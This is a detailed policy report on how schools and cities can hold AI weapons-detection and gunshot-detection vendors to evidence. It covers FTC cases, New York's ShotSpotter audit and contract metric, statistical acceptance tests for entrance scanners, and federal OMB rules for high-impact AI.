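The FTC brought all three cases during the Biden administration. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first order the FTC canceled was a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. The FTC canceled it on December 22, 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

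The FTC's reasons for setting aside its order against Rytr, given in *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, don't apply well to Evolv. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive others, but it did not allege that anyone had published a fake review or that Rytr knew of one. It accused Evolv of making false claims about its own product. In setting aside the Rytr order, the FTC also said it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Ferguson, who became FTC chairman in 2025, had dissented in the Rytr case but supported the Evolv order "in full".

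The FTC applied the substantiation rule again in April 2025, when it announced an order against Workado, which sold software to detect AI-written text and advertised nearly 99% accuracy. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts the allegation that the company had trained its model to classify only academic writing, and that its accuracy on other material was no better than a coin flip. Workado now needs competent and reliable evidence for its claims, as Evolv does. The allegation is relevant to anyone buying a school scanner based on a stadium test, because accuracy in one setting may not carry over to another.

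Cases like Rite Aid's may be less secure than deception cases because they rely on the ban on unfair practices. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. The Rite Aid complaint would probably meet that standard, since it described shoppers whom employees had wrongly searched and accused, but a case based only on a company's failure to test its system might not.

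Evolv's order still appears to be in force. In September 2026, the FTC's page on the case listed it as "pending" and mentioned no change to the order. This is weak evidence, since agencies don't always keep such pages current. But the FTC would have to go back to the court that entered Evolv's order to change it, whereas it could cancel Rytr's order by its own vote. Evolv was required to send the FTC a sworn compliance report by December 2025, but the order doesn't require Evolv or the FTC to publish it.

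### States and investors

State attorneys general enforce their own bans on deceptive marketing, and they can sometimes recover money where the FTC can't. In April 2026 the FTC and Maryland's attorney general settled a case against a group of car dealerships. More than $75 million in charges may qualify for refunds, which Maryland is handling. A similar partnership could have helped the schools that had already paid Evolv, if state law treated a school district as a consumer.

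States may hesitate for political reasons. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A general ban on false advertising also covers products that don't use AI, so it should be less exposed to the order than a law written specifically for AI. Some attorneys general also have conflicts of interest. In Kansas, the attorney general's office pays out the state's grants for ZeroEyes software, so it would be questioning its own program if it investigated that product's claims.

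Evolv's investors sued eight months before the FTC did. Their complaint, posted by the law firm Bernstein Liebhard (2024), covers people who bought the company's shares between June 28, 2021, and March 13, 2024. The investors argue that false statements about the scanner kept the share price too high. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, which tracks such lawsuits, listed the case as ongoing in July 2025. If the investors win or settle, they could receive compensation for past losses, which the FTC could not obtain for the schools.

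An investor lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal test results, although many such cases settle before the results become public. In March 2025 another shareholder sued in Delaware over similar marketing, according to Law360's *Buchan v. Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. et al*. That shareholder is suing on Evolv's behalf, so any damages would go to the company.

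## What do the contracts promise, and what can a buyer enforce?

A buyer can write the expected performance into the contract, along with what the vendor owes if the product falls short, rather than rely on the FTC for a way out of a bad purchase. New York City did this in 2021, when its police department renewed its agreement with ShotSpotter. The city's comptroller, an elected official who audits its agencies, later examined how the clause worked.

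### Terms that matter after signing

A performance metric sets what the vendor must achieve and how the parties will measure it. Without one, a buyer who records many missed weapons or false alarms may have no agreed standard to hold the vendor to.

Advertisements are a poor substitute for written contract terms. Under US sales law, a specific factual claim about goods can become a warranty, and most goods carry an implied promise that they are fit for ordinary use. But a seller can disclaim the implied promise in writing, and a clause stating that the written contract is the entire agreement can prevent the buyer from relying on brochures and demonstrations in a later dispute. A district that chose a scanner for its advertised detection rate should therefore copy that rate into the contract.

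If the vendor misses the target, a service credit reduces the buyer's bill. The right to terminate is a stronger remedy. Sacramento can end its five-year, $2.6 million ShotSpotter contract at any time without cause, according to The Denver Gazette's *Sacramento extends controversial gunshot-detection tech for $2.6 million*. The city would not have to prove that the system had failed. Evolv's contracts did not give schools this right.

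A liability cap limits what the vendor must pay for losses the product causes, often to about one year's fees. At the price proposed for Springfield, Illinois, in 2026, that would be roughly $367,000. A cap doesn't normally bind people who never signed the contract, such as the students now suing Omnilert, but it can leave a district to cover most of its own losses.

Buyers also need data. Police in New York and Detroit don't know exactly where ShotSpotter's sensors are. New York University's Policing Project had recommended in a review that the company not share the locations, for privacy reasons. A city can still test the system without them, because it knows which area the system is supposed to cover. It would learn more from the recordings that the company's staff dismissed, since those could include real gunfire.

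Confidentiality terms decide who else can see the evidence, as they did with the full NCS4 report on Evolv's scanner.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. A contract can require the vendor to disclose software changes and let the buyer test again. For ShotSpotter, the vendor should also have to disclose changes to the instructions given to human reviewers, because telling them to send out more of the doubtful sounds could change the results as much as new software would.

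### New York's 90% target

New York's police began using ShotSpotter under a 2014 agreement and had paid the company $45.4 million by June 2023. At that point, the system covered about 90 square miles with more than 2,000 sensors. The 2021 renewal added a promise that 90% of certain gunfire incidents "will be detected and located within 25 meters of the actual gunshot location". The promise applied only to outdoor shots fired without a silencer, using standard ammunition larger than .25 caliber, which excluded the common .22.

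The New York City Comptroller published the audit in June 2024. It found that the police had paid the correct amounts, that the company generally met its obligations, and that sensors were mostly in areas with many shootings. But the contract measured performance with this formula:

score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + dismissed shootings)

A missed shooting is one that police confirmed but the sensors did not detect. A dismissed shooting is one that the system detected but its software or reviewers classified as something else. The formula counts every alert as a success, whatever officers find when they arrive.

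By this measure, ShotSpotter met the target throughout 2022 in every borough except Manhattan, where it fell short in eight of 12 months. Between January and June 2023 it scored above 90% in all five boroughs.

The auditors then checked what police had found at the scene. They counted an alert as confirmed if there was physical evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call reporting the shooting. By that definition, police confirmed 20% of alerts in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% a month in the first half of 2023. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts:

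| What officers found | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

The auditors estimated that the first units to arrive spent 427 hours that month on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts. The figure is approximate because police may leave a scene before or after the recorded closing time, and it doesn't multiply the hours by the number of officers when several respond.

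The formula behind the 90% promise compares all alerts, confirmed or not, with misses that police confirmed, so the result isn't a detection rate. With 940 alerts, ShotSpotter could have missed or dismissed 104 confirmed shootings and still scored 90%. It would then have caught 122 of 226 confirmed shootings, or 54%. The actual rate in June 2023 was higher, because every borough scored above 90%, but the score alone doesn't show how much higher.

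### Why the formula rewards extra alerts

In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 30 confirmed shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 90%, even if cars backfiring had set off all of them and the system had still failed to report the same 30 shootings.

The incentive also applies to each decision by the company's reviewers. Sending an alert for a doubtful sound raises the score slightly whether or not the sound was gunfire, while dismissing it lowers the score if police later confirm a shooting. Sending the alert is therefore better for the score even when the reviewer sees only a one in 100 chance of gunfire.

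This doesn't prove that ShotSpotter sent too many alerts on purpose. Its reviewers dismiss most of the sounds that reach them, and the company may lose a customer if it sends officers too many useless alerts. The change between the summer of 2022 and early 2023 is weak evidence of over-alerting. Scores rose and the confirmed share fell, as over-alerting would cause, but the auditors had picked July 2022 because it had the lowest score, and gunfire varies with the seasons.

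The penalty was also small. If ShotSpotter missed the target in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, the city received a credit equal to two weeks of that borough's fees, or about 15% of the borough's bill for the quarter. At the average price under the 2021 renewal, that was about $3,100 per square mile. The auditors verified that the city received credits for the second and third quarters of 2022. It received none for the first quarter, Manhattan's worst, because the target took effect only that March. From August 2019 to December 2022, Manhattan scored below 90% in 30 of 41 months.

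### The police reply and the refused renewal

The police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of ShotSpotter's performance. It said officers record what they find at the scene, and that evidence discovered later can confirm a shooting. An unconfirmed alert isn't proof that nobody fired, because a revolver leaves no casings on the ground and a shooter can pick up the casings from other guns. SoundThinking had objected to Chicago's audit on similar grounds.

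They are right that 13% is only the minimum share of alerts that were real. But the department didn't track later confirmations, so it could not show how much higher the true share was. Then-Comptroller Brad Lander later claimed that "false positives" sent officers to backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. The same uncertainty undermines that claim, since police had classified only 5% of the June alerts as unfounded.

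The department also argued that faster responses save lives. In June 2023, officers arrived 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor shots, although publicly available data had suggested a gap of five minutes. Police replied that callers may wait before dialing, which would make the real advantage larger. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so police might never have learned of them without the system. This is the audit's best evidence for keeping it. The 427 hours of investigation come to about 13 hours for each of these unreported shootings.

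ShotSpotter blamed its misses in Manhattan on noise, building density and the nature of construction in Harlem. It said it had moved and replaced sensors there.

The auditors recommended that the city not renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. The department replied that it could not finish one in time and that losing ShotSpotter might endanger the public. The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained.

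In February 2025 Lander refused to register the three-year renewal because of procedural flaws, not because of the audit. His power over contracts covers only procedure. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the package included an extra one-year option that city rules didn't allow, and the police had signed it without the required legal approvals. Lander sent the contract back to the department, which could correct these flaws without changing the formula. He urged the police commissioner to insist on "outcomes" when she reconsidered it, but the rules he was enforcing didn't require her to.

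### How other cities treat evidence at renewal

News reports on recent decisions in Chicago, Detroit, Phoenix and Springfield mention no new clause like New York's. The contracts may contain performance terms that the reports left out. The public debates were mostly about price, speed and whether the technology helps at all.

Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024 and invited bids for a replacement. Nine vendors responded, including SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter. In October 2026 the city's chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a pilot in six police districts to "independently evaluate vendors' claims" before any long-term investment, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). The article doesn't mention what result a vendor must achieve to pass.

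Political pressure could lead Chicago to choose a vendor before its pilot produces any results. In November more than 72% of voters backed a return to gunshot detection, and Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reports that the pilot still had no start date and might begin early in 2027. On November 18 the city council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city could still use the pilot's results to choose a vendor if she explains the delay instead of awarding a contract by that deadline.

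Detroit's council voted 5–4 on June 30, 2026, to extend ShotSpotter for nine months at about $2.1 million. SoundThinking's own figures showed that officers had recovered shell casings in just over 12% of 24,225 incidents in 2024 and 2025, and aided a victim in fewer than 1% (Dailey, 2026, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech*). Lakeisha Brooks told the council that the system had saved her seven-year-old son, whom police found after an alert. Police said their officers were the only responders there. Neither this one rescue nor the casing-recovery rate can establish how many lives the system saves.

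Council President James Tate, a longtime supporter, voted no because of the price. He said the company had refused to renegotiate on the grounds that it was already giving Detroit a deal. That claim has some support, since the extension costs roughly $56,000 per square mile a year, compared with about $81,000 under New York's 2021 renewal. But Detroit was in a weak position to bargain, because the old contract expired on the day of the vote and the city had no replacement ready. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the contract expired without a renewal, and in August 2026 the sensors stayed on while the city held new talks with the company, as Bianchi and Lennon (2026) reported in *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*.

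Detroit is using the nine-month extension to compare rival products, and BridgeDetroit's *shotspotter contract extension approved* reports that the police are reviewing the city's use of ShotSpotter with the University of Michigan. A short extension makes sense if that review is finished before the council votes again. Detroit had a law requiring the city to publish reports on surveillance technology before such votes. In October 2025, a state appeals court ruled that the city had broken this law in 2022 by posting the reports after the vote to extend the first contract and only two weeks before the vote to expand the system.

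Phoenix made a much longer commitment in December 2026, renewing FireFLY for up to five years. Buchanan reports that the city owns 291 sensors but must pay a subscription to keep using them. This makes leaving more expensive. Researchers at Arizona State University had found only "preliminary support" for the sensors in 2021 and called for a more rigorous evaluation. The police instead relied on an internal evaluation. Buchanan had asked for more recent evaluations but had not received them.

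In Springfield, Police Chief Joseph Behl said he didn't know what share of alerts his officers had confirmed. His predecessor had put it at 23% in 2021. The city had received 3,419 alerts since January 2022, according to Illinois Times, and the price of a three-year contract had risen from $643,750 in 2020 to a proposed $1.1 million. Council members withdrew the renewal on September 1, 2026, because the mayor wanted to change its language, but she would not say what changes she wanted. Alderman Shawn Gregory had also drafted an amendment committing the city to use the alerts to decide where to clean up neighborhoods and involve residents. The amendment might help those neighborhoods, but would place duties on the city rather than the vendor. The renewal returned to the agenda on October 20 (Gardner Lara, 2026, *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal*).

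Some cities publish more data. Police in Peoria, Illinois, have a public ShotSpotter dashboard, according to WCBU (2026), and the city council unanimously renewed the contract at $316,000 a year. A dashboard lets residents follow the results, but it doesn't entitle the city to a refund if the results are poor.

### Model terms a city can borrow

Most cities lack lawyers who specialize in AI contracts, but they can borrow terms that others have drafted. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies launched by San José, California, in 2023, publishes free templates. Vendors use its AI FactSheet to describe their training and test data, how they measure performance, the conditions in which the product works poorly, and how they update the software. A separate vendor agreement provides contract language for AI purchases.

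The question about poor conditions could be especially useful to a school buying a scanner or gun detection cameras. But the vendor fills in the form, and the form sets no pass mark. SoundThinking could enter its 97% figure under performance without revealing how it handles disputed alerts. The answers are more useful to the buyer if the contract incorporates them, because a false answer can then be a breach.

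The European Union's model clauses for buying AI go further on testing. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to test the system, manage its risks throughout its life, keep logs and support human oversight. The parties write the required accuracy into the contract, and the buyer can audit the supplier. The clauses are voluntary and leave payment, acceptance and liability to the main contract. A city that attached them without adding a remedy might prove that its supplier had missed the accuracy target but still have to argue over what it was owed.

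Hundreds of agencies have joined the GovAI Coalition, and Amsterdam had its own AI purchasing terms before the EU clauses existed. There is little public evidence on how often signed contracts include either set of templates, or whether any buyer has used them to recover money.

### Rewriting New York's clause

New York's police told the auditors that they were open to a better standard but that nobody had recommended one. A revised clause could look like this:

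| Term | 2021 renewal | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Detection floor | Score of 90%, counting every alert as a success | System locates at least 85 of 100 test shots a year in each borough |
| Ceiling on unconfirmed alerts | None | Six per square mile per month, averaged over a quarter |
| Who decides the truth | Police report misses; all alerts count as correct | An outside reviewer, using all evidence found within 60 days |
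| Remedy | Two weeks of the borough's fees | A quarter of the borough's fees for that quarter, and a right to leave with a refund of prepaid fees after a second failure |

Police would fire the test shots, using real rounds, into a bullet trap at places and times the company doesn't know in advance. The pass mark is 85 rather than 90 to allow for bad luck. A system that truly detects 90% of such shots would fail about 4% of the time, while one that detects 80% would pass about 13% of the time. More shots would reduce both errors but cost more.

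In June 2023, the city had about nine unfounded or unconfirmed alerts per square mile. Meeting the ceiling of six would have meant about 275 fewer alerts and saved more than 140 hours of police time. Six is only a starting point, and a city should set its own limit after a few months of measurement. The ceiling is a count rather than a percentage because a fall in real shootings would lower the confirmed share even if the sensors worked as well as before.

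With both limits in place, the company could not improve its result just by changing how readily it sends alerts. The 165 extra alerts that would have given Manhattan a passing score in February 2022 would not help the company detect test shots, and they would count against the ceiling.

SoundThinking could reasonably object that it doesn't control how thoroughly police search. A correct alert can go unconfirmed because an officer only glanced out of the car window and drove on. Each quarter, the outside reviewer could check a random sample of unconfirmed alerts against the recordings and body camera footage, and exclude those where officers had barely searched. Fireworks would also increase the number of unconfirmed alerts around July 4, so the contract would need a higher ceiling for those weeks.

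A harder objection is that a ceiling gives reviewers a reason to dismiss doubtful sounds, and one of those could be a shot that wounded a child and that nobody else reported. The detection floor limits this risk but can't remove it. New York avoids the choice in its existing formula by giving no weight to unnecessary responses, although each one takes officers away from other calls. A city that considers a missed shooting far worse than a wasted trip can set a higher ceiling, but it should choose the number openly.

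The company might also raise its price to offset the risk of losing fees, or refuse to cover places like Harlem where buildings and noise make detection difficult. If it refused, the city would at least learn where the system is unreliable before it pays for coverage there. New York, which was paying about $7 million a year, has more power than Springfield to insist on such terms. But once a large city has won a clause, smaller ones can ask for the same wording.

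## What evidence could a district or city reasonably require?

A contract clause protects a district or city only after the contract is signed. Before then, the buyer can ask for evidence in stages, starting with the cheapest to obtain, and drop a product at the first stage it fails.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claims with data | What the vendor promises, for which weapons and at which setting | Whether the claims are true | $1,600 (one employee for a week) |
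| Independent test | The error rates of one version under standard conditions | How it performs at this entrance with these staff | $20,000 or more |
| Acceptance test on site | Whether the installed system meets the pass marks | Rare failures and later changes | Under $20,000 |
| Monitoring, with a right to leave | Whether performance lasts | Whether anyone is safer | A few staff hours a month |

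These costs are estimates. The first uses the $82,000 average that one Maryland school system reported for a full-time employee, and the second is roughly what Evolv's stadium test reportedly cost.

Before asking for claims, the buyer has to list the weapons it wants detected. When the Maryland Center for School Safety surveyed the state's 24 school systems, 22 defined a deadly weapon as roughly any object that someone makes or uses to kill or badly injure people. That definition works as a school rule, but it includes baseball bats and scissors, and no vendor could promise to detect everything it covers. A school tender on BidNet Direct is more specific, naming handguns, rifles and "knives and edged weapons". But it calls only for "minimizing false positives", which any vendor can agree to.

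A district or city would do better to ask vendors for the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes for each type of weapon, all at one named sensitivity setting. It could also ask which software version and optional packages were used in the tests. Three Maryland school systems said they had skipped certain software packages to save money, so a vendor's results could come from a fuller product than the one a school buys.

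For the independent test, a buyer of walk-through detectors can use an existing program in which the Safety Equipment Institute, an ASTM affiliate, checks products against ASTM standards. According to Security Magazine, researchers at NIST cut the time for an exhaustive test of a walk-through detector from almost 9,000 hours to 66. The buyer still has to check which sensitivity setting was tested. NIST explains that under the Justice Department's older standards, laboratories test each detector at the sensitivity the manufacturer supplies, so the result may not hold at a school that chooses another.

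### How many test weapons are enough?

Suppose testers carry guns through a scanner 20 times and it catches every one. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of a perfect score in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance drops to 5%. For small miss rates, a simple rule gives nearly the same answer:

95% upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, since 5% is one in 20. For 20 clean trials the exact limit is 14%, so a scanner that misses about one gun in seven would still get a perfect score one time in 20. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% takes 59 clean trials, and ruling out 1% takes 299. A vendor whose scanner finds all ten guns in a demonstration has ruled out only miss rates above 26%.

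The formula assumes that trials are independent, but 59 trials with the same gun in the same bag are not. For example, a scanner might always detect a pistol in eight of ten possible positions and never in the other two. A tester who picks one position at random and repeats it 59 times has an 80% chance of a perfect score, even though the scanner misses a fifth of guns overall. If the tester picks a new position at random each time, the chance of a perfect score is about two in a million. Repeating a trial shows whether the scanner gives consistent results for that position, but almost nothing about the positions that weren't tested.

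False alarms are much easier to measure because every harmless student who walks in is a test. If 1,500 students walk in one morning and 5% set off a false alarm, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance, and the rate could be several points higher on a rainy day when students carry umbrellas or a day when the band brings its instruments. A buyer should measure over about two weeks, even though one morning provides enough entries.

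Camera gun detection takes longer to check, because even a few false alerts a year may be too many. The same rule applies to time, so a school would need three months without a false alert to rule out a rate above one a month. Ten similar schools running the same software could together collect that evidence in about nine days.

### An acceptance test for an entrance scanner

The test below is for a school with 1,500 students. The district writes down the pass marks before the equipment arrives, and the vendor chooses one sensitivity setting and keeps it throughout.

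| Part | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mornings | Run the scanner for ten arrivals and search everyone it flags | False alarms on at most 5% of harmless entries |
| Handguns | Carry five guns in eight positions with three bag loads (120 carries) | At most six misses |
| Knives | Carry five knives in four positions with three bag loads (60 carries) | At most six misses |
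| Comparison | Repeat every pass through an ordinary metal detector | None; the district weighs the difference against the price |

Testing on ordinary school mornings comes first because it is cheap. If the scanner stops 20% of students, the district can return it without testing whether it detects guns.

*The Missing Piece in Weapons Detection Procurement*, an opinion article in Campus Security Today, instead recommends that districts validate detection first and only then consider speed and nuisance alarms. This rightly prioritizes detection, but it's risky if the vendor can change the detector's setting between the two steps. The order matters much less if the setting stays locked.

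Someone at the district also has to take responsibility for the equipment's setting. Trump warns school leaders not to treat a manufacturer's "standard" setting as proof that the equipment meets their needs, and asks who approved the trade-off between detection and speed. The superintendent could sign the test plan that specifies the setting.

The weapons test takes place on a Saturday with no students in the building. Thirty adults of different builds make 30 passes each, six of them with a weapon, for a total of 180 armed passes and 720 harmless ones. The testers draw lots to decide who carries what and when. Each combination of weapon, position and bag load comes up once, so a pistol might be at someone's ankle on one pass and between a laptop and a water bottle on another.

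The Partner Alliance for Safer Schools (PASS), a group of volunteers from education, public safety and the security industry, gives similar advice in a white paper. According to *School safety*, a trade-press summary, PASS prefers testing with real firearms, with safety precautions and ideally a police officer present, and recommends varying where the gun is and which way it points. For harmless test items, it suggests umbrellas, hard eyeglass cases and tin pencil cases. Xtract One's *The Weapons Detection Testing Protocol Security Directors Actually Need* is more extensive, covering 13 body locations and several sensitivity settings. Xtract One sells scanners and may favor tests that suit its own, but its advice to test many locations is sound for any scanner.

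The walkers should arrive in groups, as students do, because a scanner that works on one person at a time may flag the wrong person in a crowd. The operators know that a test is under way but not who is armed. One in five walkers has a weapon, so the operators will probably search more carefully than on a school day. The testers should therefore record separately the weapons that set off no alarm and those that set off an alarm but that the guard fails to find. The pass marks for the scanner count only the first kind of miss, and the district can use the second to judge how much training its staff need.

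The handgun pass mark separates good scanners from poor ones fairly well:

| True detection rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 98% | 99% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 90% | 4% |

A scanner that detects 95% of guns would fail the test about four times in ten by chance. The district could allow one retest with new combinations, as long as it counts and discloses both attempts. The retest would raise the chance of passing to 85% for that scanner and to between 7% and 8% for one that detects 90%. The district should also look at the misses for each gun, since all six could involve the same small pistol, which would then have been missed in a quarter of its 24 carries. Five guns can't represent every gun, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner detects one of an unusual design.

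The test compares the scanner with a metal detector because a district could buy that cheaper machine instead. The same people carry the same items through both, so only the passes where their results differ show which machine detects more. Suppose the metal detector catches ten weapons that the scanner misses, and the scanner catches two that the metal detector misses. If the machines were equally good at detecting weapons, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The scanner might still be worth buying if it needs fewer staff or clears the line much faster, so the testers should time both machines.

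The Saturday test would cost about $17,000 if the walkers are paid $30 an hour, four police officers $80 an hour, and an outside expert $1,500 a day for five days. That is less than 0.5% of the $3.7 million Utica spent on its scanners. For a school buying one $100,000 scanner, the test would add 17% to the price, which is hard to justify unless other schools share the cost.

### Testing after the purchase

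An acceptance test shows only how the scanner performs on the day of the test. To check that it keeps working, staff could carry a test weapon through it five times a month, when no students are around. A year without a miss would give them 60 successful trials, enough to rule out an average miss rate of 5% if they varied the weapon and its position. NIJ's standard for metal detectors includes field test procedures and drawings of test objects. A district could use objects made from these drawings as safe substitutes for weapons, but it would first have to confirm during the acceptance test that the scanner responds to them as it does to real weapons.

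Detection systems in Nashville's schools had found at least six guns by March 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*. Nashville could measure how often those systems miss a weapon by testing them with planted weapons.

The district should decide in advance what counts as failure here too. For example, two failed monthly checks in a row could trigger a full retest, and a failed retest could allow the district to use its contractual right to leave.

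### How small buyers could share the cost

A state could run the weapons test once for each product its schools want to buy. Kansas set aside $10 million for gun detection in 2025, and a $100,000 test would have taken 1% of that. The state already had numerical thresholds, so it needed only a public trial of whether each bidder met them.

Each district would then need only a short check for faulty installation. Suppose testers carry weapons through the scanner 20 times and the district allows up to two misses. A scanner that detects 98% of weapons would pass more than 99% of the time, while one whose detection rate had dropped to 70% because of bad installation would pass less than 4% of the time. The check is enough to catch a serious fault, though 20 trials are far too few to prove a high detection rate.

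Districts without state help could pool their results. In Maryland, three school systems use walk-through detectors with AI for daily entry. If each ran 20 test carries with no misses, none could rule out a 13% miss rate on its own, but together, with 60 carries, they could rule out 5%. This works only if all three use the same model, software version and setting. The pooled rate is also an average that could hide one badly adjusted machine, so the districts should compare their separate counts too.

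For its study, Maryland collects information from individual schools and keeps it confidential. It could still publish results for each product, pooled across schools, which would be useful to parents and wouldn't identify a school's weak entrance.

Grants give states the most direct influence. A state can refuse to pay for any product that hasn't passed a public test, and can let districts spend part of the grant on the local check. The grant conditions should specify acceptable error rates and should not include patents or sales in other states. The organizer of a cooperative contract could set the same conditions for its members.

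### Maryland's study and the existing guidance

Maryland might have been the first state to give its schools such advice. Its legislature ordered a two-year study of weapons detection, with a final report due on December 1, 2026. As of December 5, the Maryland Center for School Safety did not appear to have published it. The interim report includes no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. According to the interim report, the final report will include recommendations and formal evaluations of the technologies' efficacy, bias and privacy.

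Those evaluations may provide little evidence. The law requires the Maryland Center for School Safety to request any available assessment of the technologies, which is much less work than testing them. If vendors have only their own trials to offer, the state will collect those. The center also told legislators that evaluating technology for about 400 middle and high schools would take more than six months.

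National guidance is even more general. The Partner Alliance for Safer Schools (PASS) *School Safety and Security Checklist* (2025) sorts security measures into four tiers, from basic to most advanced, and lists camera gun detection only in the fourth. The Justice Department's COPS Office summary of the tiers also puts metal detectors in the fourth and notes that many schools may not need such measures. The checklist tells schools at every tier to assess the vendors of new products, but it gives no detection or false alarm rate that a product should meet. The summary of the PASS white paper describes test methods but doesn't give the results a product needs to pass.

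The white paper also had help from the industry. Evolv's *The PASS Weapons Detection White Paper* says the company took part in the group's weapons detection roundtable. It makes sense to consult vendors because they know the technology well, and the advice to test with real guns does little to favor a weak product. But a group that includes vendors may struggle to agree on a pass mark that some of their products would fail.

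ASIS International, an association of security professionals, published a school security standard in August 2025. Its announcement describes a framework for a school's whole security program, including threat assessment and emergency planning, and mentions no performance levels for detectors (ASIS International, 2025). Campus Security Today (2024) reported that the draft set minimum requirements without prescribing how schools should meet them. The standard therefore seems unlikely to specify how many guns a scanner must catch. ASIS was already revising it in 2026 and could add test methods then.

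### Delay, refusals and updates

Officials under pressure after a shooting may feel they can't wait for tests. On February 8, 2026, Montgomery County, Maryland, told families at three high schools about a short trial of AI weapons detection, SecurityInfoWatch reports. The next day, a 16-year-old brought a gun to a district high school that wasn't in the trial and shot a classmate. That August, Ramirez reported on questions about how quietly the superintendent had signed the contract for a screening pilot. Parents could reasonably ask both why the equipment wasn't in every school and what the district had learned from it before signing.

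The tests above would take about a month. At the earlier assumption of one fatal attack per 10,000 schools a year, the chance of an attack at a given school in that month is one in 120,000, so waiting adds at most that much risk, even if the system is perfect. The risk is much higher after a specific threat, but the school can respond the same day with police, locked side doors and $210 handheld wands. Purchases also take time without testing. Kansas received bids in October 2025 and did not let schools apply for the software until January, which left enough time for a test.

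Vendors may refuse to bid if the terms are too demanding. Kansas got three bids despite its numerical thresholds, and CurvePoint agreed to performance criteria at Hempfield, so at least some vendors will accept such terms. A company may refuse because it doesn't want to spend a day testing for the sale of two scanners, so a refusal doesn't prove that its product is bad. The buyer can make refusal less likely by paying for the test and keeping the details of individual misses confidential. If every vendor still refuses, the buyer should ask them which term is the problem before dropping any terms.

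Software updates are a harder problem because a vendor can change the product the week after it passes. Staying on the old version is also risky. Security Magazine warns that an organization with an outdated detection system could be found negligent or lose insurance coverage after an incident. Some Maryland school systems hesitate to allow the network connections that updates need, so schools with the same model may already be running different versions.

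A district could repeat the 20-carry check after each major update, and the state could repeat its full test once a year. For camera software, a cheaper method is for the district to keep the video from its acceptance test, run each new version on it and compare the results. The vendor must not get a copy of this or any other test footage.

A standard can also be too strict. If a state required proof of a 99% detection rate, a scanner that catches 95% of guns would almost certainly fail, and a school that would have bought it might end up with no scanner. National School Safety and Security Services' *ASIS School Security Standard heavy on security hardware products and technology mandates* criticized the draft ASIS standard for the costs and legal liability it could place on school leaders. The ASIS draft is a different kind of standard, but a required detection rate could also create liability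 if a lawyer later used it against a small district that couldn't afford a scanner that met it.

A state can reduce this risk by publishing each product's error rates and letting districts choose, setting a minimum standard only for purchases that use state money. It can also approve products separately for each type of weapon. A school mainly concerned about guns could then use a scanner that detects handguns but misses knives, as long as the approval clearly states that the scanner may miss knives.

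## What can purchasing rules achieve for high-stakes AI in general?

Governments use AI to help read medical scans, identify suspects and decide who receives benefits, and they buy much of it from private vendors. Purchasing rules can set conditions on those sales without a new law. The US federal government, a far larger buyer than any school district, has had such rules since 2024 and rewrote them in 2025.

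### What federal agencies have to test

The main rules are in two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. Russell Vought, who directs the office, signed both. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must:

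- test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use;
- assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects in writing;
- get a review of that assessment from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system; and
- have an official sign to accept the risk.

Afterward, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal. If the vendor won't share its code, the agency must still run the test, which it can do by giving the system inputs and observing the outputs. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it.

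The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when law enforcement uses it to detect weapons, or when it controls access to government buildings. An entrance scanner at a federal office building would therefore normally qualify, but the memo binds only federal agencies, so it wouldn't cover the same scanner at a public school. It apparently doesn't apply to schools that buy detectors with federal grants either, since they are buying for themselves.

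M-25-21 covers uses of AI from translation to medical diagnosis, so it sets no maximum error rates. An agency could find that a scanner misses 40% of knives and still comply, as long as it recorded the result, judged the performance adequate and had an official accept the risk. The memo also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive individual requirements. It exempts small, temporary pilots from most requirements, even though agencies usually run pilots to test a system and the pilots can expose people to its errors.

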